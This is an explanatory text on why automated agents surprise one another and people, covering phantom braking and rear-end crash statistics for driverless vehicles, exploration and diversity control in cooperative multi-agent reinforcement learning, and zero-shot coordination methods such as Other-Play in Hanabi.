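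| Crash type | Human drivers | Share | Driverless Waymo vehicles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hits them from behind | 200 | 20% | 120 | 37.5% |
| They hit another vehicle from behind | 200 | 20% | 18 | 5.6% |
| All other crashes | 600 | 60% | 182 | 56.9% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 320 | 100% |

Automation has removed most of the crashes that a careful vehicle can avoid by itself, but fewer of those that depend on the driver behind. Crashes that depend on the driver behind therefore make up a larger share of the remaining crashes.

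The figures for junctions could have a similar explanation. Out of every 100 crashes involving human drivers in the Wisconsin data, about 35 happened at junctions and 65 elsewhere. If automated vehicles had 25 crashes at junctions and 11.5 elsewhere over the same distance, junctions would account for 68.5% of their crashes, the share that the Wisconsin team found, even though they would be safer than human drivers in both places. The share would also rise if the vehicles spent more time on city streets with many junctions. Nobody can tell from the shares alone which of these happened, or whether junctions are harder for automated vehicles.

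A lower rate doesn't rule out hesitation as a cause either. Suppose that gentle, attentive driving alone would have cut strikes from behind to 0.40 of the human rate, and that unexpected stops then added half as many again. The result would be 0.60, the figure Teoh and colleagues found. A third of the remaining strikes would then be due to unexpected stops, although the vehicles would still be safer than human drivers overall.

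Earlier data were worse for automated vehicles. In *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, Goodall (2021) analysed Californian crash reports from October 2014 to March 2020. He compared them with a study that had fitted instruments to the cars of more than 3,500 drivers, so that both sets of data included minor bumps. Other vehicles struck automated vehicles from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human-driven vehicles.

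Much of this gap seems to be due to where the vehicles were driving. The human rate was 7.6 in business and industrial areas (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 9.4). Waymo's rate in and around Mountain View was 10.4 (7.5 to 14.0), so the two could be similar. Cruise, which tested in downtown San Francisco, had a rate of 43.6. Goodall also found that automated vehicles were more likely to be stationary than moving when struck. He thought that when and where they stopped was a more plausible factor than unexpectedly hard braking.

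Goodall's results and those of Teoh and colleagues may differ because the software improved, but the two studies also counted different crashes. Goodall included all companies and all contacts, however slight, while Teoh and colleagues' comparison covered only driverless Waymo vehicles and crashes serious enough to report to the police. They judged that only 22% of the reported crashes met or might meet that standard. Waymo vehicles could therefore have fewer serious rear-end crashes than human drivers and still be bumped from behind more often at 3 mph.

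### Phantom braking

Phantom braking, in which a vehicle brakes hard for no visible reason, is a clearer case of unpredictability than waiting too long at a junction. *Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles* (2024) explains it through signal detection theory, which describes how a detector separates real signals, such as a pedestrian at a crossing, from noise. Software that brakes on weak evidence will rarely miss a pedestrian but will often brake for nothing. Requiring stronger evidence reduces needless braking but makes the software miss more pedestrians. The driver behind sees an empty road ahead, so the braking looks random even if the software follows a fixed rule.

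The delay this causes can be enough to cause a crash. If two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap of at least its speed multiplied by its driver's reaction time. At 30 mph, an extra half second of reaction time adds 6.7 metres to that gap.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that experts at first blamed drivers for following too closely, but reports of phantom braking kept increasing. Cummings and Bauchwitz then studied crashes at Cruise, Waymo and Zoox in *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*. According to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), the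 paper covers more than 200 crashes over two years. In nearly half of them, another vehicle struck the automated one from behind, about twice the share among human drivers. Cummings attributes many of these to phantom braking. In the paper, about half of the crashes involved a vehicle reacting to an object that was not there, while failure to detect a real object caused only 10%.

In the table above, a falling rate roughly doubles the share, so a doubled share can't establish the cause by itself. Cummings's case depends on judging that the vehicles braked for nothing, which is harder to do from reports with little detail. In her study, Waymo had about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles, and Cruise and Zoox had at least 3,000, against 224 for the average human driver. But she considered those comparisons scientifically invalid, and Land Line notes that the automated vehicles had driven too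 few miles for the differences to be statistically significant.

NHTSA can demand data from manufacturers that outside researchers cannot get. It has opened and since closed three investigations into unexpected braking, which NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) and NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) summarise:

| Company | Vehicles | Investigation | Crashes identified | Outcome |
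|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 1,194 | December 2022 to August 2024 | 10, of which 4 caused injury | Recall and software update |
| Zoox | 258 | May 2024 to March 2025 | 4, of which 3 caused injury | Recall and software update |
| Tesla | 695,000 | February 2022 to June 2026 | None | No action by the manufacturer |

The regulator concluded that the Cruise and Zoox vehicles had contributed to the crashes listed, which is stronger evidence than a share of all crashes. All seven crashes with injuries involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. There were few crashes, though, and the files don't show how often surprising stops lead to harm. NHTSA counted 7,632 hard-braking events at Cruise, about 760 for each crash, but that count includes appropriate braking. Cruise told the regulator that its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers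 did.

In both recalls, one cause was the vehicle's own failure to predict the traffic behind it. Cruise's software sometimes misjudged the path of a closely following vehicle and braked. Zoox described a motorcyclist who came up quickly from behind and crossed from the left to the right side of the lane. Its software wrongly predicted a collision and braked harder than necessary. Such braking can create the danger it is meant to prevent, because people behind have no reason to expect it. IoT World Today's *Investigators Demand More Info on Amazon’s Self-Driving Vehicles* quotes a letter in which NHTSA raised this point with Zoox.

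The Tesla case concerned driver-assistance systems, which need a human driver's attention. Owners typically complained that their cars had lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports from owners and the company, but it identified no collisions. The size of the slowdown helps to explain why. A car that loses 15 mph over two seconds shortens the gap to the car behind by about 7 metres if the following driver doesn't react, and a two-second gap at 65 mph is 58 metres. Complaints later fell to 19 incidents in 2025 and three in 2026 before the case closed. NHTSA cited the low demonstrated hazard in closing it, but added that this was not a finding that no defect exists.

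### A simulated car among jaywalkers

A simulation can hold the road constant and change only how people behave on it. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car together with 12 simulated pedestrians. The map was 120 metres square, with a crossroads and a T-junction, and the car could reach 30 km/h. Each pedestrian followed a planned route and learned when to go and when to wait. At the start of each 50-second run, the program gave each pedestrian a tendency to jaywalk, τ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A pedestrian who decided to go then jaywalked with probability 0.25τ and otherwise used a crosswalk. The car could not observe τ, and the pedestrian's choice would still have been random if it could.

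The car earned reward for progress towards its goal and lost it for collisions and for speeding near people in the road. In 500 test runs it reached its goal 78% of the time and hit a pedestrian 14% of the time. The best of the simple hand-written drivers managed 35% and 33%. The team also trained a car alone, among scripted pedestrians who never wait, and then tried each car with each kind of pedestrian:

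| | Pedestrians who never wait | Pedestrians who learned to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Car trained alone | 20% collisions | 16% collisions |
| Car trained with pedestrians | 16% collisions | 14% collisions |

Changing only the pedestrians or only the driver lowers the collision rate from 20% to 16%. Changing both lowers it to 14%, but a further drop that small could be chance in 500 runs. Pedestrians who wait for a fast-approaching car therefore seem to help about as much as a better-trained driver.

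Jaywalking made up 13% of crossings but was involved in 62% of collisions, about 11 times the risk of a crosswalk crossing. The car averaged 8.08 m/s within 3 metres of a jaywalker, against 5.43 m/s near people on crosswalks. It started to brake an average of 3.4 seconds after a jaywalker stepped into the road. Aryan and colleagues interpret the speed difference as a sign that the car did not anticipate jaywalkers. Location may explain part of the difference, since a car can learn to slow down at every crosswalk and drive faster in between, regardless of who is there.

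The team also varied the amount of jaywalking, using the co-trained car:

| Share of crossings by jaywalking | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 13% | 16% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 28% |

Large amounts of jaywalking raised the collision rate, but removing jaywalking lowered it by only one percentage point from the usual 16%. If former jaywalkers had taken on the lower risk of people using crosswalks, the rate should have fallen to about 7%. This may be because a run ends at its first collision, so a car that no longer hits a jaywalker early on keeps driving and may hit someone else. Jaywalkers' 62% share of collisions therefore greatly overstates how many collisions would disappear if jaywalking stopped. Crash reports can mislead in the same way about hesitation or phantom braking, and real traffic can't be rerun without those behaviours.

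The collision rates are weak evidence about real streets, because the study used a single invented map and pedestrians designed to be difficult. It presents the 14% as a relative improvement rather than a measure of safety.

### Isolating the effect of surprise

The most convincing evidence would come from a randomised trial. An operator could run two versions of its software on the same streets, choosing at random each day which vehicles use which. Both versions would stop equally often and brake equally hard, but one would begin to slow earlier or give drivers behind a clearer cue. If vehicles running that version were hit from behind less often per stop, predictability would be the likely reason. Braking would have to be equally hard because gentler braking could also explain the result.

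Such a trial would need a large fleet. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 150 strikes among the ordinary vehicles and 105 among the others. At the rate Goodall found for Waymo's early vehicles, each group would have to drive around 14 million miles, and more if the rate has since fallen. An operator could get an answer sooner by counting how often the driver behind brakes hard, which is much more common than a crash, if hard braking also predicts crashes.

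Operators who won't run a trial could still release data for a case-control study, the design Kloeden and colleagues used to study speed. Researchers would compare the seconds before each crash with moments when a similar vehicle stopped at the same place in similar traffic without being hit. They would score how surprising the vehicle's behaviour was at each moment, using only what the driver behind could have seen. The scores would have to come from a model or from people who did not know which moments ended in a crash, because anyone who knows the outcome can easily call the behaviour unexpected.

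Driving simulators offer tighter control. Volunteers could follow a car that always brakes equally hard, sometimes for a pedestrian they can see and sometimes for no visible reason. The difference in their reaction times would directly measure how much surprise slows them. However, they may follow more closely than they would on a road because they know they cannot get hurt.

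## How much variety can agents that learn together afford?

An agent that is still learning has a reason to be unpredictable. Suppose a delivery robot has tried two corridors once each, and the first took 40 seconds while the second took 60 because a trolley was in the way. If the robot always picks the corridor that looks faster, it will never find out that the second usually takes 30 seconds. A simple remedy, ε-greedy exploration, is to take a random action on a small fraction ε of steps and the action that currently looks best on the rest.

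When a robot works alone, exploring slows down a few of its trips. In a team, one agent's random action can also disrupt what the others are doing. How much exploration hurts the team depends on coherence, the degree to which the agents' actions fit together as one joint plan.

### Exploring separately or together

Suppose that a plan works only if every agent does its part, as when several robots carry a long beam, and that each of n agents explores independently on a fraction ε of steps. The plan is intact on (1 − ε)ⁿ of steps. If the agents share one random draw instead, they all explore on the same steps, and the plan is intact on 1 − ε of them however many agents there are. With ε at 5%:

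| Agents | Plan intact, separate draws | Plan intact, one shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 95% |

With separate draws, the 50 agents could keep the plan intact on 95% of steps only if each explored on at most about one step in 1,000, and they would learn very slowly. Sharing the draw works like the traffic light in the crossing game, where both cars act on the same random event. Agents that search separate rooms don't need to share a draw, because one agent's detour doesn't disturb the others.

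### Partners that keep changing

Most reinforcement learning methods assume that the same action in the same situation always has the same chance of success. This assumption fails when agents learn at the same time, even without exploration, because each agent's partners are part of its environment and their policies change as they learn. This problem is called non-stationarity.

The crossing game gives a simple case. Suppose two cars both yielded at their last meeting, and each now picks the best reply to what the other did. Both go, and they crash. Each then learns that the other goes, so both yield next time and neither moves. If they keep learning at the same time, they alternate between crashes and standoffs forever, because each picks the best reply to the other's last move just as the other changes it.

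One common remedy is centralised training, in which a critic, the part of the program that estimates how good an action is, receives the observations and actions of all the agents. This makes the critic's task stable and allows it to attribute a bad result to the partner's action. Once training ends, the agents still act on their own observations. However, they must come across a good joint plan during training before the critic can estimate its value correctly.

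### The climbing game

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied how exploration and the structure of a game affect which equilibrium learners reach. Their climbing game is still in use as a test, for example in *QSIM* (2026). Two agents each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same score:

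| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The agents have no conflict of interest, and the best plan is for both to choose A. But suppose that agent 2 is new to the game and picks each action a third of the time. Agent 1's average scores are

A: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3

B: (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 = −7.7

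C: (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.7

Agent 1 therefore learns to choose C. Agent 2 makes the same calculation down the columns, gets −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, and also learns to choose C. They score 5 when they could have scored 11. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this effect, known as relative overgeneralisation. A learner judges an action by its average result across the partner's actions, so it underrates an action that works well only when the partner chooses the matching action.

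Less exploration helps, up to a point. Once both agents mostly choose C, agent 2 can raise the score from 5 to 6 by moving to B, and agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by following. With ε-greedy exploration, agent 2 gains from moving only if agent 1 explores on fewer than 12% of steps, and agent 1 gains from following only if agent 2 explores on fewer than about 8%.

The agents are stuck when both play B. With ε at 5%, agent 2 plays B on 58 of every 60 steps, so agent 1 scores an average of −28.8 when it tries A. Both agents try A on the same step only once in 3,600 steps. If agent 2 switched between A and B, A would be agent 1's best choice only if agent 2 chose it more than 77% of the time.

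Using a critic that is given both agents' actions does not solve this by itself. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the climbing game to show that, on average, such a critic changes each agent's policy in the same direction as a critic given only that agent's action. Each agent still has to choose without knowing its partner's action, so the bad outcomes with A count against A with either critic.

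Another game from Claus and Boutilier combines this problem with the choice between equally good conventions. In the penalty game, as described in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), both agents score 10 if one picks the first action and the other picks the third. If both pick the first action or both pick the third, each scores k, which is zero or negative. If both pick the middle action, each scores 2, and every other combination scores 0. Against a partner that picks at random, the first and third actions each average (k + 10)/3 and the middle one averages 2/3, so the middle action looks best once k is below −8.

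Results in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) fit this calculation. Three of the methods it compared averaged 10 a round when k was 0 but only 2 a round when k was −25 or lower. The paper's own method averaged 10 in every case, and it reached 11 in the climbing game, where the others got 6 or 7. It gives less weight to results that fall short of expectations, since a partner's exploration may have caused them. This optimism suits a game in which every bad result comes from poor coordination, but on a road it could teach a car to discount real dangers, such as ice.

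### One plan for a whole episode

A team could instead test A properly by agreeing to try it together. MAVEN, a method from Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), arranges this with a shared random variable. At the start of each episode (one complete run of the task), the program draws a value and gives it to every agent as an extra input. Training encourages different values to produce visibly different team behaviour, so each value comes to represent a joint plan. In the climbing game, one value could mean "both choose A".

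The agents keep the same value of MAVEN's variable until the episode ends, which matters for plans that bring a reward only after many steps. Suppose that success takes ten unusual joint actions in a row, and that the team has a 1% chance of drawing the right one on each step. Even if the agents shared each draw, they would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If one value of the variable stands for the whole sequence, the team only has to draw that value once to perform all ten actions.

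After training, the difficulty is that agents acting separately must still draw the same value. Roy, Barde and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that MAVEN requires every agent to hold the same random seed. In their method, CoachReg, a central program called the coach sees all the agents' observations during training and picks one of four sub-policies for the whole team. Each agent learns to predict the coach's choice from its own observations, so the agents can later switch sub-policies together without the coach when the situation changes.

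Maria Dimakopoulou and Benjamin Van Roy studied a different kind of team in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their agents act in separate copies of the same unknown environment and pool what they learn. They cannot get in each other's way, but they can waste effort by all trying the same thing. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy argue that efficient exploration makes three demands:

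- Adaptivity: each agent uses new information as soon as any agent finds it.
- Commitment: an agent keeps to a plan long enough to reach whatever it set out to investigate.
- Diversity: the agents investigate different things.

Three familiar methods each fail to meet one of these demands. If every agent assumes the best about whatever it has not yet tried, they all head for the same place. If every agent draws a new random guess about the environment at each step, they behave differently from one another but keep turning back halfway. If each agent keeps one guess for a whole episode, it ignores what the others discover in the meantime.

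Seed sampling meets all three demands. Each agent keeps its own random seed, which together with the pooled data determines the agent's current guess about the environment. The agent then follows the best plan under that guess. New data change the guess, the fixed seed keeps it from changing erratically, and different seeds lead agents to explore different places. Whether agents should explore with the same seed depends on the task. Robots carrying a beam together need the same seed, while robots searching separate buildings do better with different ones.

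### Training agents to be predictable to teammates

Roy and colleagues also tested whether predictability itself helps a team learn. They began with two agents that acted as the wheels of a vehicle on a track. Each wheel turned left or right, and the vehicle moved only if both turned the same way. In a second version, the first agent still chose a direction, but the second chose only whether to agree or disagree with it. The agents learned much faster in the second version. When the second agent disagrees, the vehicle always stays put, so the first agent's exploration adds less noise to what the second learns.

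Their method TeamReg carries this idea over to tasks in which nobody can write the rule by hand. Each agent predicts its teammates' actions from its own observation. Training adds two terms to the usual objective. One penalises an agent for predicting its teammates badly, and the other penalises it for acting in ways that its teammates fail to predict. An ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes, dropped the second term. The table shows average scores, with standard errors over ten training runs:

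| Task | Standard method | Predicting teammates only | TeamReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: three agents cover three landmarks | 159 ± 6 | 183 ± 10 | 216 ± 12 |
| Bounce: two agents joined by a spring bounce a ball to a target | 4.0 ± 1.6 | 3.8 ± 1.5 | 5.8 ± 1.3 |
| Chase: two agents corner a faster prey | 834 ± 80 | 946 ± 69 | 917 ± 90 |
| Compromise: two tied agents each seek their own landmark | 18.1 ± 1.1 | 12.9 ± 0.9 | 8.8 ± 0.9 |

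Only the Spread results clearly support the idea. There, being predictable added 33 points to what the agents gained from predicting others. Roy and colleagues also count Bounce as a significant improvement, but the difference from the standard method is smaller than its standard error. In Chase, the ablation scored slightly higher than TeamReg, although they write that TeamReg was ahead on every task except Compromise.

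Compromise is the only one of these tasks where the agents have separate rewards. In many TeamReg runs, one agent became docile and the other dragged it around to collect rewards for itself. This imbalance appeared only when training weighted predictability heavily. CoachReg did much better on Compromise, averaging 31.1. CoachReg was also the only method to score goals reliably in a simulated football game, where TeamReg did no better than the standard method.

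Teammates' prediction errors in Spread rose again once the agents began to master the task, because the task reward then outweighed the penalty. Predictability may therefore help most at the start, when rewards are rare and agents have little else to guide them.

### Measuring and setting diversity

Agents in Spread can be predictable and still behave differently, for instance if one always takes the landmark on the left. System Neural Diversity (SND), the measure by Bettini, Shankar and Prorok that the first section introduced, puts a number on such differences. For n agents and a set O of observations,

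SND = 2 / (n(n − 1)|O|) × Σ W₂(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o))

where the sum runs over every pair of agents i and j and every observation o. The fraction turns the sum into an average. W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to become the other. If each agent draws its action from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

W₂ = √((μᵢ − μⱼ)² + (σᵢ − σⱼ)²)

In an example with two cars and two observations, car 1 steers −0.5 on average (to the left) when it sees an oncoming vehicle, and car 2 steers +0.5. On an empty road, both steer 0 on average. If both cars have a standard deviation of 0.1 throughout, the distances between their action distributions are 1 and 0, and the SND is 0.5. If both standard deviations rise to 0.4, the cars become much harder to predict, but the SND remains 0.5. SND does not measure the level of noise that agents share, though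 it would include a difference in how noisy they are.

Diversity Control (DiCo) holds a team at a chosen SND. It builds each policy from a part that all agents share and a deviation that belongs to one agent:

πᵢ(o) = shared part(o) + (target SND / current SND) × deviationᵢ(o)

"Current SND" means the diversity of the deviations before scaling. If the target for the two cars is 0.2, DiCo multiplies their deviations by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. They then steer −0.2 and +0.2 when they meet another vehicle, which gives distances of 0.4 and 0 and an SND of 0.2. The target fixes only the average distance, so the agents still learn in which situations to differ.

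The shared part reduces a major drawback of diversity. Ten agents with separate policies must each learn to dribble a ball from scratch, because they can't pool their experience to improve a single policy. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) used DiCo to look for a good balance in simulated soccer. In a two-a-side game without kicking, a diversity target of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5. Identical players tended to chase the ball together. In a five-a-side game with kicking, players with no limit on their diversity became extremely different and failed to learn the game.

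Some five-player teams developed a goalkeeper, although all the players had the same body and nobody had assigned the role. A team with a target of 0.2 played 10,000 matches against a team of identical players and won 50.6%. The rest were losses or matches without a goal. Each soccer setting had only three training runs, so the best targets are rough estimates.

Bettini and colleagues also found that lasting differences between agents can help a team explore. Four agents started where four corridors met, with food at the end of each corridor, and could see only their immediate surroundings. Teams that had to keep their SND at 2 or above found all the food and learned faster than less diverse teams. An agent that consistently prefers one corridor reaches its end sooner than one that picks a random direction at every step.

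A single average doesn't show how the differences are arranged. Suppose four agents form two pairs. The SND is 0.3 both when every agent is 0.3 from every other and when each pair is identical and the two pairs are 0.45 apart. *Structured Diversity Control* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures diversity within and between groups separately, then combines the two with adjustable weights. In a game in which five to seven pursuers chased two targets, DiCo's pursuers often all followed the same target, while those using Structured Diversity Control split up. Average reward rose by up to 47.1%. Some of this gain may come from the grouping itself, since the designers set the number of groups to match the number of targets.

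Measuring SND also becomes slow in large teams, because it compares every pair of agents and 500 agents form 124,750 pairs. *Graph-SND* (Ray, 2026) estimated it from a random tenth of the pairs, which cut the time per measurement from 15.5 seconds to 1.6. In DiCo tests with 50 agents, the estimate kept diversity within 1% of its target.

### When different policies earn more

Whether a team should have any diversity depends partly on how its reward combines the agents' work. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) models agents that each divide one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner rule turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and an outer rule turns those scores into the team's reward. The gain from diversity is the best possible reward when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best possible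 reward when they must all divide it the same way.

Suppose two robots have an hour each to search two rooms. If they start at the same door and search in the same order, a second robot only repeats the first one's work, so a room's score is the larger of the two efforts. The team's reward is the score of the worse room. Identical robots do best by spending half an hour in each room, for a reward of 0.5. If each robot takes one room, the reward is 1, a gain of 0.5. The table gives the gain for other rules:

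| Team reward | Task score is the smallest effort | Task score is the average effort | Task score is the largest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse task | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average of the tasks | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Better task | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether diversity brings a gain depends partly on how the inner rule responds to inequality. A rule is Schur-convex if its result never falls when the same total is spread less evenly, and strictly Schur-convex if the result always rises. It is Schur-concave if the result never rises. Amir and colleagues prove that diversity brings no gain if the inner rule is Schur-concave. If the inner rule is strictly Schur-convex and the reward rises with every task score, diversity brings a gain unless the best identical plans all put every agent on one task. Specialists are therefore useful when one agent's full effort on a task achieves more than two half-efforts and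 the team needs several tasks done.

These proofs assume that agents can divide their effort freely. If each robot must spend its whole hour in one room, diversity also helps in another cell of the table, where effort is averaged across robots and the team is scored on its worse task. Identical robots then leave one room empty and score 0, while robots that split up score 0.5.

Amir and colleagues then trained four agents on four tasks with all nine pairs of rules, and the gains matched the theory. In simulations with moving agents, the gains changed in size, but the theory still predicted which rules would produce one. The gain disappeared when agents with a shared policy could sense each other well enough, because each saw a different scene and they could divide the work without having different policies. How agents' movement affects the gain remains an open question.

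### Tuning diversity during training

For most real tasks, nobody knows the best target in advance, and testing each candidate requires a separate training run. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Jerath, 2026) proposed Adaptive Diversity Control (ADiCo), which adjusts DiCo's target during a single training run.

ADiCo moves the diversity target slightly up and down in a regular wave. After each round of training, it tests the team over 200 episodes and checks whether the reward rises and falls with the target. Suppose the target is 0.5 and the wave moves it by 0.1. If the team averages 0.82 with a target of 0.6 and 0.78 with a target of 0.4, more diversity seems to help, so ADiCo raises the target. Filters remove slow changes in reward, such as general improvement with practice.

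Patel and Jerath tested ADiCo with three agents on two tasks, with five training runs for each version. In a navigation task, diversity settled near 0 with one goal, near 0.8 with two and between 1.2 and 1.3 with three. With three goals, it reached the same range from starting targets of 0, 0.5 and 1. When the agents had to balance a ball on a platform, diversity stayed low. Agents whose diversity had no limit did worse on this task as they grew more different, and failed with the heaviest ball. ADiCo's rewards were about as good as those from the best of nine fixed targets, with roughly a ninth of the training.

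ADiCo can settle on a diversity target that is better than nearby targets but not the best overall. It also sets one target for the whole team and stops adjusting it when training ends. If opponents or the environment change at the same time as the target, the method may attribute the effect of those changes on the reward to diversity.

### Stable roles and random steps

Teammates can learn to rely on a goalkeeper, even though it always behaves differently from them, but not on an agent that takes random steps. In the decomposition from the first section, watching a partner reduces the uncertainty about its type, I(A;T), but not its own randomness, H(A|T).

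Suppose half the robots in a warehouse normally keep left and half keep right, and each explores by taking the other side at 10% of meetings. A worker meeting a robot for the first time has 1 bit of uncertainty about which side it will take. After the robot has passed on the left twice, it is 81 times as likely to be a left-keeper as a right-keeper, and the uncertainty about its next pass is 0.50 bits. More meetings can reduce this only to 0.47 bits, the entropy of the exploration.

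Agents can change roles and still be predictable if their partners can see the reason for the change. In *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agents take on new behaviours when an event occurs, such as a door opening or a teammate dropping out. A teammate that sees the door open can learn which behaviour follows, but it could not do so if the agents switched at random times.

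None of this requires a robot to explore near people. Developers can train it in simulation, where a collision only means restarting the simulation, and turn exploration off before anyone meets the robot. Roy and colleagues, for example, kept the random part of their agents' actions constant for the first half of training and then reduced it steadily to zero. However, agents that learned to choose C in the climbing game because their partners were erratic may keep choosing C after everyone has stopped exploring. Such caution could be useful around people, who sometimes act unexpectedly, but it wastes time among reliable machines. Training with varied partners and penalising a high entropy rate, which later sections describe, also affect how agents behave after training.

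A robot that keeps exploring among people puts them at risk. The simulated cars in Tartu choose an action ten times a second. A real car that did the same and explored on 5% of steps would take a random action every two seconds on average. Even at one step in 10,000, it would take one about every 17 minutes, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would take one every second. A shared random draw would help the cars coordinate with each other, but not with a pedestrian, who has no access to it.

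A robot that keeps learning while it works among people also makes their environment non-stationary. A worker who has learned where the robot usually stops will be wrong if its policy changes overnight. A developer can limit this by keeping the policy fixed while the robot works, retraining it in simulation with the data the robot collects, and telling the people nearby what has changed in each new version.

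## Why do agents trained apart misread one another?

An agent that never acts randomly can still confuse a new partner. Self-play makes this likely because an agent that practises only with copies of itself learns what works with those copies. If several ways of coordinating work equally well, chance decides which one it learns. Researchers test for this problem with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs and compare the result with each agent's self-play score. Coordinating with a new partner without any prior practice or discussion is called zero-shot coordination.

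### How chance picks a convention

*Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013; first presented in 1996) describes two agents that each move left or right and score 1 if they end up in the same place. Each agent counts the other's past moves, starting as if it had already seen one of each, and goes whichever way the other has gone more often. The counts start level, so both first moves are random. If both agents go left, each has counted two lefts and one right, and they go left forever. If they go different ways, each switches to the other's side and they fail to match again. The counts are then level, so both choose at random again. On average, they first match in the third round.

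Half of all pairs settle on left and half on right. Every agent is then consistent, but two agents from different pairs match only half the time. Experience also makes the mismatch harder to repair. If an agent that goes left meets one that goes right after each has had 100 successful meetings with its old partner, they will fail to match 100 times in a row before either has a reason to change.

In a harder version, each move goes the wrong way 10% of the time, and each agent sees only where the other ended up. Two agents that both try to go left then match 82% of the time, and a run of wrong moves can break their convention. Boutilier proposed that agents use evidence they can both see to rule out the alternatives, and then stop reconsidering.

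### Ten levers

Strangers who meet only once have no time to build up counts. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate this problem with a ten-lever game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each pull one lever without communicating, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The players have no shared labels for the nine 1-point levers.

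Consider a game in which two agents score only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and a tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine because a match there scores more. Two agents trained separately then match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that each agent can single out and expect the other to single out too.

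In the terms of the first section, these agents have no randomness of their own. An observer who knows that each of the nine levers is equally common has log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, of uncertainty, all from not knowing the agent's type. Another self-play agent predicts worse, because every partner it has had pulled the same lever as it did. If it gives that lever a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other eight, its expected surprise is 8.6 bits.

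### Playing with strangers and with people

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, gives agents much more room for private conventions. Players can see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25, and the third mistake ends the game. Because hints are scarce, self-play agents give them extra meanings. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but a separately trained partner took it to mean "play your second card".

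Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and paired them up. Two of the methods used Other-Play, a change to self-play that the next part explains. Two added an extra task, in which agents predicted whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard:

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
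| With the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not notice that the first group of agents could hardly play with each other.

The team also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. A high score with agents trained by the same method is therefore weak evidence that an agent can play with people.

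Micah Carroll and colleagues reported a similar gap in 2019 in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks must prepare and serve soup in a cramped kitchen without getting in each other's way. Their self-play agents did much worse with people than with their own copies. Agents trained with a model of human play, built from recorded games, did better with people.

### Removing arbitrary choices

Other-Play modifies self-play by randomly relabelling what one partner sees and does before each training game, using only relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, this shuffles the nine equal levers, so an agent that always pulls "lever 3" matches its partner's "lever 3" only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is not shuffled, because moving it would change the payoffs, so an agent that pulls it earns 0.9 every time. In 30 training runs, Other-Play agents settled on the 0.9 lever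 and went on to match each other. In Hanabi, the method shuffles the colours, so agents cannot develop a secret meaning specific to blue hints.

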